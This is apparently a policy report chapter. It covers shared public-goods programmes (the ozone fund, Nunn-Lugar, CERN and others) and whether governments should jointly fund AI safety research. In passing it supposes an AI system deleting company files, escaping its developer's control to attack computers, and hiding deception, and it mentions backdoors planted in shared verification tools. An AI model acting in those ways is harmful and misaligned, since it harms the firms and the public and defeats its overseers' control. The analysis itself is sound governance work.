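The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once the usual refrigerator coolants, destroy this layer. Rich countries had released most of them, but by the late 1980s China and India expected to make refrigerators for hundreds of millions of homes. Both stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs, until its members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

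In practice, the incremental cost is more complicated than the price difference between two coolants. A hypothetical refrigerator factory, for example, uses 60,000 kilograms of CFCs a year.

| Item | Amount ($) |
|---|---|
| New equipment | 700,000 |
| Extra running costs for two years | 140,000 |
| Savings from the new process | −40,000 |
| **Incremental cost** | **800,000** |
| Share of a part-owner from a rich country (25%) | −200,000 |
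| **Grant** | **600,000** |

The owner knows these costs better than the Fund does and has an incentive to exaggerate them. The Fund therefore capped the cost per kilogram avoided, at $13.76 for household refrigerators. This factory's cost is $13.33. The owner has to pay for any extra production capacity herself. A committee of seven donor and seven recipient countries approves the grants, and neither group can outvote the other.

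Donors replenish the Fund every three years, and each owes a share based on the United Nations scale. The budget grew from $160 million in 1991–93 to $540 million in 2021–23, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Replenishment* page. It rose to $965 million for 2024–26, but UNEP's *Decision XXXV/1* shows that $429 million of this was to come from the previous period's contributions and other sources. New contributions come to $525.6 million, about 11% more, before inflation, than the $475 million that IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022) gives for the previous period. Donors are due to settle the 2027–29 budget in November 2026, which will show whether agreed shares protect a programme from the recent cuts to ordinary aid.

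Countries have cut their use of the ozone-depleting chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol by about 99%. A 2022 United Nations scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by around 2040 over most of the world and by around 2066 over Antarctica.

IGSD, an environmental group that campaigns on the protocol, attributes the protocol's success "in large part" to the Fund (IGSD 2023). That is fair for developing countries but not for rich ones, which received nothing from the Fund. The US government had estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost to Americans even if no other country did so, and chemical companies were already developing substitutes.

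The Montreal Protocol's trade measures also helped persuade countries to join. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the protocol, or buy products containing CFCs from them. Suppose switching chemicals costs a developing country 6 and brings it a benefit of 1, a trade ban would cost it 4 if it didn't switch, and the Multilateral Fund offers it 4 if it does. With only the ban or only the payment, the country would be worse off by 1 if it switched, but with both it would be better off by 3.

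| Policy | Country joins | Country stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −5 | 0 |
| Trade ban only | −5 | −4 |
| Payment only | −1 | 0 |
| Both | −1 | −4 |

The country joins only if it faces both the grant and the trade ban. The real Fund aims to cover the full incremental cost. In this example that would be enough without the ban, but no grant covers every expense a government and its firms face. The ban also stopped manufacturers from moving to a country outside the agreement. The threat was credible because refusing to import a few refrigerators did the members little harm, whereas going back to CFCs to punish a free rider would have damaged their own ozone layer.

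Scientists can check compliance without having to trust governments. In 2018 they reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 were rising when they should have been falling. Researchers used air measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. China cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

### Paying a former enemy to disarm

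When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 7,000 of its long-range nuclear weapons were in Russia, 1,500 in Ukraine, 1,300 in Kazakhstan and 80 in Belarus. Some of the soldiers guarding them were not getting paid. US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had just persuaded Congress to let the Defence Department spend up to $400 million to help move, store and destroy Soviet weapons. This effort became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which, according to the Arms Control Association, dismantled weapons, secured dangerous materials and created civilian jobs for weapons scientists.

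The United States had so much to lose from a stolen warhead that it began funding work to prevent such thefts without waiting for other countries to contribute. The Defence Department spent roughly $8 billion over two decades, and the energy and state departments spent billions more. Other rich countries joined later. In 2002 the G8 promised $20 billion over ten years for similar work, half of it from the United States.

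By 2012 the programme had deactivated about 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroyed more than 900 intercontinental missiles. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. These results are unusually well verified for a foreign aid programme, because inspectors watched crews cut up the missiles.

Money was only one cause. The 1991 arms treaty START I already required deep cuts, and many of the missiles were near the end of their working lives. Ukraine also received reactor fuel in return, along with promises to respect its borders, which Russia later broke. If Russia would have scrapped 60 of every 100 missiles anyway, the programme accounts for only the other 40, plus any benefit from destroying the 60 sooner. Critics in Congress also complained that American money let Russia spend its own on new weapons. But in the 1990s the Russian state could barely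 pay its army, so it's hard to believe it would have dismantled so much so quickly by itself.

The programme's best-known failure was a plant in Siberia for disposing of rocket fuel. The United States spent nearly $100 million on it without a firm commitment from Russia to deliver the fuel, then learned in 2002 that Russia had used the fuel to launch satellites.

Russia left in stages, starting in 2010, when President Dmitry Medvedev ordered its withdrawal from the Moscow science centre, which was part of the same effort. In October 2012 the foreign ministry said Russia would not renew the agreement behind Nunn-Lugar on its existing terms. When the agreement expired in June 2013, a narrower one replaced it. Some work on nuclear security continued, but American help with destroying missiles and chemical weapons ended. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and the West imposed sanctions, Moscow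 refused most of the remaining help.

Russian officials said they could now afford to do the work themselves. They also disliked letting Americans into secret sites and objected to rules that protected American contractors from paying for accidents. Both objections already applied in 1992, but Russia had accepted the arrangement because it needed the money, and oil revenue had since ended that need.

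The missiles stayed destroyed after Russia left the programme, but guards and inventories have to be funded every year, and the United States can no longer check whether Russia is doing so.

### Jobs for weapons scientists

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, and a sister centre opened in Ukraine. The centres gave former weapons researchers grants for civilian work, in the hope that they would have less reason to sell their skills to North Korea.

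It is hard to know whether this worked. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reported that about 300 scientists from the main Soviet germ weapons organisation had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but that nobody knew how many had gone to countries trying to develop such weapons. One former laboratory director recalled offering his services to the Chinese embassy in 1992.

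Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, half of whom had received Western grants. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The figure was 12% among those with Western grants and 25% among the rest.

That 13-point gap may overstate the effect of the grants. Scientists who win foreign grants tend to be better connected and have better prospects at home, which could make them less interested in going to Pyongyang even without the money. But Ball and Gerber found that Russian grants did not reduce willingness to go, so being good at winning grants can't fully explain the gap. Western grants might still go to people who already liked the West.

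The survey's coverage is a bigger problem. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, the nuclear ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people Western governments worried about most. The State Department's science centre programme also paid for the survey that evaluated it. And scientists who told an interviewer they would "consider" moving to Iran would not necessarily have gone.

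Even if the grants halved willingness, they may have reduced the danger by less than half. The National Academies warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed American atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, could do serious damage. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 scientists with dangerous knowledge are willing to sell it, and that each of them has a 1% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one sells is 92%, and it would still be 70% if the grants cut the number willing to 120.

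Scientists could also pass on what they knew without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) described how the danger had shifted towards training foreigners inside the former Soviet Union. In 1998 Russia cited national security when it closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg.

Some critics thought the grants made matters worse. One told the Lincoln Daily News (2011) that the money had kept weapons institutes alive, which probably cancelled out any good it did. The Moscow centre's defenders replied that it had built a civilian research community almost from nothing in a country where 85% of scientists had once worked in military laboratories. In the survey, 61% of scientists agreed that Western money had encouraged more work with non-military uses. Both sides could be right, since an institute can do more civilian research and still keep its weapons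 staff together.

### Nuclear help in return for restraint

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, also helps its members use nuclear technology. It trains cancer doctors, supplies laboratory equipment and advises on reactors. This help is part of the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Most of the help directly benefits only the recipient, but other members benefit when the recipient keeps its promise not to build weapons.

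By 2010 the agency was spending $114 million a year on 890 projects. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) tested whether countries receiving this help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. It used data from 1972 to 2000 and focused on nuclear fuel cycle projects, such as finding uranium, making reactor fuel and designing reactors.

Countries with more fuel cycle projects were more likely to have a weapons programme, after allowing for military disputes, nuclear-armed rivals, economic strength and other nuclear projects. An average country had 0.7 projects in a given year and a 0.14% predicted chance of having a weapons programme. With 4.1 projects, the chance rose to 0.75%. For a country resembling Iran in 2000, a similar increase raised the predicted chance by 12 percentage points.

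The study also gives examples of how this could happen. The IAEA spent about $400,000 helping North Korea look for uranium between 1987 and 1994. A former inspector said that uranium for Pakistan's weapons came from sources that the agency's projects had developed.

One objection is that countries that already want a bomb will ask for more help with uranium, and Brown and Kaplow accept that causation probably runs both ways. This matters a great deal for the claim that the help creates new nuclear powers, but hardly at all for an agency deciding whom to help, because assisting an existing weapons programme is bad enough. Very few countries have sought nuclear weapons since 1972, so a handful of cases such as Pakistan and Iran can strongly influence the result.

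Other scholars doubt that peaceful help is dangerous overall. Hymans (2011) argued that civil nuclear cooperation often hampers weapons work in developing countries, partly because scientists with foreign contacts can leave. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) points to how governments offset the danger. They have always feared that reactors would lead to bombs, so they inspect reactors and put pressure on countries that seem to be cheating. If Miller is right, inspections make the help safer, but that doesn't make it a good idea to help a determined proliferator find uranium.

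Studies like Brown and Kaplow's compare countries in a world where the treaty already exists, so they cannot measure the value of the whole bargain. If the promise of nuclear help persuaded dozens of governments to sign the treaty and accept inspectors, the programme could have prevented more weapons than it assisted. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, but alliances and the cost of a bomb also help to explain this.

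### CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had twelve founding members and now has 25. A particle accelerator is a best-shot good, because several small ones can't do the work of one large one. Each member's contribution depends on its average net national income over recent years, so Germany pays about a fifth of the total and small members pay around 1% or less. A government that wants a new machine must pay its fixed share of the cost, as NATO members did for their shared depots.

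CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its findings and stay out of military work. A country could therefore read the research without contributing anything. Countries join anyway because members also get benefits that CERN can withhold from others, including staff jobs, a vote on which machines to build and most of the contracts for building them. These benefits discourage free riding without keeping the physics secret. CERN can also withdraw cooperation as a sanction, as it did in November 2024 when it ended its cooperation agreement with Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine.

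CERN's best-known results are the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 and the World Wide Web, which one of its scientists invented to help physicists share information and which CERN made free for anyone to use in 1993. Pooled money made the Higgs discovery possible, because no European country was going to build the Large Hadron Collider alone. The web was a lucky by-product, and forecasts of what a programme will deliver should not count on another like it. Someone else would probably have invented something similar, but might not have made it free.

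A single rich country can also build large accelerators, as the United States has, but in 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which was planned to be larger than CERN's machine, after spending about $2 billion on it. CERN's members have also quarrelled over money, and Spain left for 14 years, but one parliament can't cancel a shared project so easily.

### Conditions of success

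These five programmes suggest four conditions that help a shared programme succeed. They do not prove that these conditions matter, because they are famous cases chosen in hindsight and differ in many other ways.

| Programme | Measurable result | Few essential parties | Can exclude or penalise free riders | Low weapons value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Yes | No | No | Mostly |
| Ozone fund | Yes | Fairly few | Yes | Yes |
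| Nunn-Lugar (missiles) | Yes | Yes | Only by stopping payment | No, but it removed weapons |
| IAEA help | No | No | Weakly | Not for fuel cycle work |
| CERN | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A measurable result seems to matter most. WHO sent independent commissions to check that smallpox was gone, and Indonesia told them they could go anywhere and question anyone. Donors therefore knew when to stop paying, and governments felt safe enough to stop vaccinating. The IAEA has no comparable measure, since it can count training courses but not the bombs that countries decided not to build.

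A programme is more likely to succeed when it depends on fewer countries, because any one of them can make it fail. If each country has a 95% chance of doing its part, the chance that all of them do is 81% for four countries but only 20% for 31, the number where smallpox was endemic in 1967. The smallpox campaign succeeded despite those odds by trying again. When refugees carried the disease back into Bangladesh in 1972, WHO's staff returned and eventually stopped it. A programme that gets only one attempt in each country should depend on far fewer countries.

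The ability to penalise free riders mattered more for protecting the ozone layer, where polluting was profitable, than for eradicating smallpox, which nearly every country wanted. Stopping payment is the weakest penalty because it doesn't deter a government that no longer wants the money, as Russia's departure showed.

The weapons value of a shared public good is harder to judge than it looks. The absence of smallpox threatens nobody, but the virus became a better weapon once countries stopped vaccinating. The Soviet Union, which had proposed eradication and donated most of the vaccine, also prepared to exploit the result. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its germ weapons programme, later said that the programme had kept tons of the virus in stock.

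Sometimes a programme can remove its most dangerous part. After India's nuclear test of 1974, the IAEA stopped offering help with enriching uranium and separating plutonium. The fuel cycle projects that worried Brown and Kaplow accounted for less than 6% of project spending in 2010, so the agency could drop the riskiest of those and keep training cancer doctors. But this requires knowing which projects are risky. Between 1998 and 2006 the US government looked into 1,565 projects that might help a country build weapons, and the agency had provided only a title for 97% of them.

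## Whether AI safety research should be funded jointly

The IAEA's members found that help with peaceful technology can also help a country build a bomb. Governments considering joint funding of AI safety research face a similar problem. A training method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and perhaps a better weapon. Whether joint funding is a good idea therefore depends on which research it supports and who can use the results.

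A low risk of AI catastrophe is a public good in the strict sense, like the absence of smallpox, but the research that lowers the risk is not, because whoever does it can keep the results secret. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* distinguishes the shared good from the tools for producing it. Someone can therefore believe that AI safety benefits everybody and still oppose publishing a particular finding.

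### Five kinds of safety research

| Kind of research | Can its owner withhold it? | Does it also improve capabilities? | Type of shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Yes, until publication | Slightly | Summation |
| Alignment techniques | Yes, until publication | Often | Best-shot to invent, weakest-link to use |
| Interpretability | Yes, until publication | Sometimes | Best-shot |
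| Verification tools | Yes, but a secret tool is of little use | Rarely | Best-shot to invent, weakest-link to use |
| Incident data | Yes | Rarely | Summation |

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves, such as whether it will help a user break into a bank's network. Shared tests are a summation good, because each country can add tests that others lack. For example, a Thai speaker is more likely to notice when a system gives dangerous advice in Thai.

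Evaluations mostly measure a system without improving it, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* But testers also need techniques for finding the most a system can do, and developers can use those techniques to improve performance. Language models did much better on many tasks when researchers told them to "think step by step", and some developers later built that instruction into their systems. Anyone trying to build a system with a dangerous ability can also use a test for that ability to measure their progress.

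Alignment techniques are methods for making a system do what its developers intend. In one well-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to produce the kind of answers that people rate highly. This made models safer and much more useful, so companies adopted it without a subsidy. Inventing such methods is a best-shot problem, since one good method is worth more than ten poor ones. But a single developer that ignores a good method can still cause a disaster, which makes adoption a weakest-link problem, so a government that funds the discovery still has to get companies in other countries to use it.

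Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to work out why it gives the answers it does. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* warns that better interpretability might enable riskier applications, but it also lists interpretability tools among the work that governments might credibly separate from capability research. Both could be true of different projects. For example, a tool that flags deception in a finished model is probably safer to share than a detailed account of how the model learned to plan.

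Verification tools let an outsider check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. The country being inspected has to trust the tool, and few governments would trust one that a rival designed alone. Developing the tools jointly therefore makes them more useful as well as cheaper. The work also reveals little about how to build a powerful model. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its chips or its security, and a partner might plant a flaw in a tool and use it to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them.

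Incident data are records of what has gone wrong, such as an AI system deleting a company's files or helping a criminal. Everyone can learn from a report, but the company that files it bears the embarrassment, so companies have good reason to free ride. Existing databases rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies keep quiet. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

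### What a country can safely give a rival

Bucknall and colleagues judged possible areas of cooperation between rivals by four risks: joint work might advance AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or let the rival do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They concluded that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and shared protocols than on evaluations and shared infrastructure such as computing clusters. A protocol, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly consists of what the parties already know, so developing one together exposes few secrets.

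Their assessment is based on reasoning and examples, and does not measure how much any project would leak. It also covers only the risks of cooperation, so a project could be very safe to share and still achieve almost nothing. Governments sometimes choose such projects because nobody objects to them.

A country with a lead sometimes has good reason to share safety technology. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. They made an accidental war less likely without making Soviet missiles more powerful, and the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

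The closest equivalents in AI are probably shutdown mechanisms, access controls and incident response procedures. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* classifies all three as safety work clearly separable from capabilities work, but it considers technical alignment research and methods for supervising very capable systems closely tied to capabilities.

AI research has often spread through cooperation. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing introduced a way of building very deep neural networks that greatly advanced the field. Although nobody presented this work as safety research, it shows how hard it is to confine a useful idea to the country that paid for it.

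### Would developers spend the savings on speed?

The main objection to sharing safety research is that developers may use it to develop AI faster. If the research makes precautions cheaper, a company could take the same precautions as before and spend the savings on building more powerful systems.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of such a race. Each of *n* developers has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

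A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the developer doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. If one developer lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But there was already a 1/*n* chance that it would win, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *x*. Developers stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

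(*x*/μ) × *s* × *e* = *x*/*n*, which means *s* = μ/(*en*).

(If the answer is above 1, they choose complete safety.)

With two developers, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, there is a 50% chance of disaster. Adding a third developer raises the chance to 67%. Reducing *e* to 0.5 with two developers leads both to choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and merging rival teams into joint projects. A jointly funded safety laboratory would not merge the racing companies, though it might help build trust between their governments.

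In the original model, each unit of safety always reduces a developer's score by 1. If it instead reduces the score by *a*, the formula becomes *s* = μ/(*aen*).

Now suppose that two developers with *e* = 1 receive shared research that cuts the cost of safety by a third.

| | Cost of safety (*a*) | Spread of capability (μ) | Safety level | Speed given up (*a* × *s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
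| Before the research | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Safety gets cheaper | 0.67 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Safety gets cheaper and the developers get closer | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 62.5% |

In the second row, the research works as its funders hoped. The developers give up as much speed as before but get more safety, and the chance of disaster halves. Each developer prefers being more careful to keeping its safety level at 0.5 and going faster, because cutting a precaution now gains it less speed than before, while winning with an unsafe system is just as dangerous.

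In the third row, the research also helps the weaker developer build better systems, which halves the spread of capability. The race is then so close that skipping a few precautions could easily decide it. The developers give up only half as much speed for safety as before, so they have used the gain from the research to go faster, and the chance of disaster rises to 62.5%.

In this version of the model, shared research makes a disaster less likely only if it cuts the cost of safety by a larger proportion than it narrows the spread in capability between companies. If it makes safety a third cheaper, for example, it must narrow the spread by less than a third. A common definition of an incident would almost certainly meet this condition, but a new training method might not, especially if it helps a weaker company more than a leading one.

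### What rivals know about each other

Information can also make the race more dangerous. In the original example, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 67% if each of the two developers knew only its own capability, or if both knew everything about each other.

A developer that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. In the example, it chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so a developer with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1 and one with 0.8 chooses 0.4. If everyone's capability is known, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.1 and *e* = 1, its safety level is 0.1.

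This is an argument against publishing very detailed results from evaluations. But companies already advertise their test scores, so rivals would learn little from a government report. If the report identified a dangerous system before its release, the benefit would probably outweigh the harm.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that weaker competitors take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes rational developers, while *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a race. Falling behind led them to choose unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, those that are behind most need cheap safety methods, but they would also gain most from any capability research mixed in with those methods.

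### Speed and the time left for research

A race also leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their systems twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work. Extra money can pay for more researchers but can't always make up for lost time, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

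*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this problem in more detail. In the model, three companies race from an AI system that can automate programming to one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each devotes half its computing power to making AI more capable and 5% to safety. The race lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
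|---|---|
| The companies race | 75.0% |
| They race, but each must spend 25% of its computing power on safety | 53.6% |
| A common rule limits how much research each does | 4.1% |

The percentages are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose many of the other inputs. The comparison is still useful because it shows that, in the model, the result depends more on time than on computing power. Using five times as much computing power for safety yields only about 1.6 times as much learning, while the common rule lengthens the race from 18 months to 69 and so gives safety researchers almost four times as long.

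Real safety research might have better returns than this, particularly if three companies are now separately discovering the same things. But a government that funds safety research and does nothing about speed is probably choosing the weaker policy. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed.

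Gan also found that if every company published its capability findings at once, all of them would slow down to the pace of the common rule. In the third row of the earlier table, by contrast, narrowing the gap between developers made a disaster more likely. The results differ because closely matched developers in the earlier model can still win by cutting corners, whereas in Gan's ideal case nothing a company does can put it ahead. Partial sharing may therefore be more dangerous than either complete secrecy or complete openness. In practice, sharing is partial, because companies publish late and keep some of their work private.

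The objection about racing is therefore a good reason to withhold some kinds of safety research, but a much weaker reason to withhold verification tools or incident reports, which do little to help a laggard catch up. Waiting is also risky. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research at all.

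### Who pays now

Canada and Germany have made the largest recent commitment. In September 2026 they promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. LawZero is developing what it calls Scientist AI, a system meant to give reliable answers and predictions without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero hopes the system could also supervise AI built by companies.

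| Funder | Recipient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Canada and Germany | LawZero | Up to C$300 million |
| Earlier donors, to August 2025 | LawZero | More than US$35 million |
| Nvidia | LawZero | Computing power |
| Canada's AI safety institute | Its UK counterpart | $1 million |

The money will pay for more researchers, computing power and an office in Berlin, according to LawZero (2026). BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reports that two Canadian data centre companies will provide the computing power. When the grant was announced, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", and the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, mentioned good jobs. As at CERN, such national benefits can make it easier to fund research that other countries will use.

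LawZero's plans also show how hard it is to fund safety research without also funding capabilities. LawZero says it aims to train "highly capable, transparent and safe models", and it expects Scientist AI to speed up scientific discovery. If the approach works, it will produce an AI system that is powerful as well as safer. Canada and Germany may be happy with that, but other governments would want to know who could use the system.

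The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, spreads its money more widely. It supports research on keeping advanced AI systems transparent, predictable and responsive to human oversight. Canada joined in July 2025, according to the law firm DWW, and pledged $1 million (BetaKit, *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*). The commitment to LawZero is up to 300 times as large. The comparison is a little unfair because Germany is paying part of the LawZero grant, but governments do seem much keener to fund a laboratory at home than a grant programme run from another country.

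Countries also share work without pooling much money. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government testing bodies, has run a pilot exercise using software from two member countries, *Inspect* from the UK and *Moonshot* from Singapore. The American and British institutes have also jointly tested an OpenAI model before its release. Each government pays its own staff, so this cooperation needs no common budget, but it depends on every institute keeping its funding.

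All of this funding is tiny next to what companies spend on AI. Worldwide investment in AI was on track to exceed $400 billion in 2026. The grant to LawZero is a little over US$200 million, which would be about 50 cents for every $1,000 of that investment even if LawZero received it all in one year. A jointly funded laboratory therefore could not afford to build the most advanced systems itself and would need access to companies' models. The ratio doesn't prove that safety research is short of money, because most of the $400 billion pays for chips and data centres.

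### What companies would fund anyway

Public money is useful only if it pays for research that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose a training method costs 50 to develop and would bring a company 80 in extra sales, because customers prefer a chatbot that does what they ask. The company would develop it without help, so a grant of 50 would only increase its profit.

An incident database, by contrast, can be worth its cost to all its users combined even if it is not worth the full cost to any one of them, as with the shared disease laboratory. A government that pays for the database creates something that would not otherwise exist. If it also requires companies to report incidents, the database will contain more than they would have volunteered.

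Companies therefore often have most reason to fund research that also improves their products. For this reason, the public-goods argument and the racing objection both support the same policy, which is that governments should generally leave that work to companies and spend their own money on verification, incident data and independent tests. An exception is an alignment method that looks promising but would take too long to reach the market or would make a system less profitable. LawZero may be in that position. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that it had raised just over US$35 million by August 2025. The governments have promised about six times that amount, and the earlier donors are unlikely to have provided the whole sum.

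Government funding for safety research also gives companies a reason to describe general improvements in their models as safety advances, a practice known as safety-washing. Funders can reduce the problem by asking independent researchers whether a model that uses a safety method behaves less harmfully than an equally capable model that doesn't.

Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay for AI safety research when a handful of companies create most of the danger. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* warns that calling AI safety a global public good can dilute the responsibility of leading developers. Governments can require AI companies to pay for tests of their own systems, as they require drug companies to pay for clinical trials. They could also charge developers a levy to fund research that benefits all developers. Joint public funding makes most sense for work that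 must be independent of the companies, or that several governments need to trust.

### Three designs

A joint laboratory suits research that needs one large effort, such as a new approach to alignment. Members could share the cost by a fixed formula, as CERN's members do. A large computing cluster would let researchers run experiments that no university could afford, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that it could also serve as a testbed for verification tools. But the same computing power could be used to train a dangerous system, so rivals would have to watch one another closely.

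A new laboratory could also take too long to set up. ITER, a fusion project whose members include the United States, Russia and China, is nine years behind schedule. AI models that anyone can download are only about 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, so a safety laboratory that opened nine years late would probably have missed the systems it was meant to study. Canada and Germany avoided much of this delay by funding an existing laboratory.

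Governments could instead pool their money and award grants to national institutes. This suits evaluations and incident data, where many separate contributions add up. An institute could keep its most sensitive tests to itself while sharing software, results and general methods. If one government stopped paying, the others could continue. But every member will want its share for its own institute. Dividing US$200 million equally among ten institutes would give each US$20 million, which might pay for good testers but not for the computing power that a large alignment experiment needs.

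Under a third design, a club of allies would fund research and keep the sensitive parts to itself. This makes sense for testing whether an AI system can attack a power grid, because the testers may have to know how the grid is protected. The Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada and Germany launched in February 2026, is an early example. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes the alliance's purpose as strengthening cooperation on advanced technologies among "trusted partners".

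A club can punish free riders by excluding them, but withholding a safety method from a rival may harm the club itself. Suppose a rival's AI system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would do 1,000 units of damage to the club, and sharing the method would lower that chance to 8%. Sharing would reduce the club's expected damage by 20 units, even if the rival paid nothing. The club should keep the method secret only if sharing it would also give the rival capabilities that would do the club more than 20 units of damage, which is again the problem of relative gains.

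| Design | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | Alignment research that needs a lot of computing power | Slow to build, and partners could misuse the computers |
| Pooled grants | Evaluation methods and incident data | Members may spread the money too thinly |
| Club of allies | Tests that involve military or infrastructure secrets | The method may never reach a rival that needs it |

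Governments can fund different kinds of safety research in different ways. They could start with pooled grants for incident data and open evaluation software, which cost little and can begin quickly, and leave secret tests to small groups of allies. A joint laboratory is riskier, but would be easier to justify if its founding agreement required it to publish methods that mainly improve safety, with an independent panel deciding which methods qualify.

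Advanced countries with no stake in the main strategic rivalry may be well placed to begin. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* suggests that they could act as safety entrepreneurs, developing methods that neither rival would accept from the other. Canada and Germany fit that description fairly well, but both are American allies, so China may not see them as neutral. They also do not control the American and Chinese companies that would have to use these methods.

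### The United States and China

Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers already collaborate on AI research more than researchers from any other pair of countries. China has also been the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers since 2017, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

Their governments have done much less. The American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023, and officials held a dedicated dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a new dialogue, Axios reported that month. Another exchange was due by November.

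An incident channel fits what Bucknall and colleagues considered feasible between rivals. The two governments would need to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to be reported, and how quickly to report it. Experts can work that out for very little money, and neither government has to pay the other. The channel would be most useful if an AI system escaped its developer's control and began attacking computers in both countries, since each government might otherwise suspect the other of ordering the attack.

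Some Chinese institutions also want to go further. The World Internet Conference report called for coordinated evaluations and for ways to check whether developers keep their safety commitments. It had a co-leader from the University of Cambridge and contributors from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. None of the contributors spoke for a government, so the report is better evidence of what Chinese experts are willing to discuss than of which agreements the Chinese government would sign.

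Verification research is the most promising thing for the two governments to fund together. Each could pay its own scientists to work on the same open designs, such as a device that confirms how many chips a data centre is using without revealing what they are computing. The methods are at an early stage and may fail. But if Gan is even roughly right that limiting speed reduces risk far more than extra safety spending does, the governments may eventually want such a limit. Neither would accept one without a way to check that the other was complying. Building and testing the tools could take years, so the research would have to start before the two governments reached any agreement.

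## Whether AI capacity building makes anyone safer

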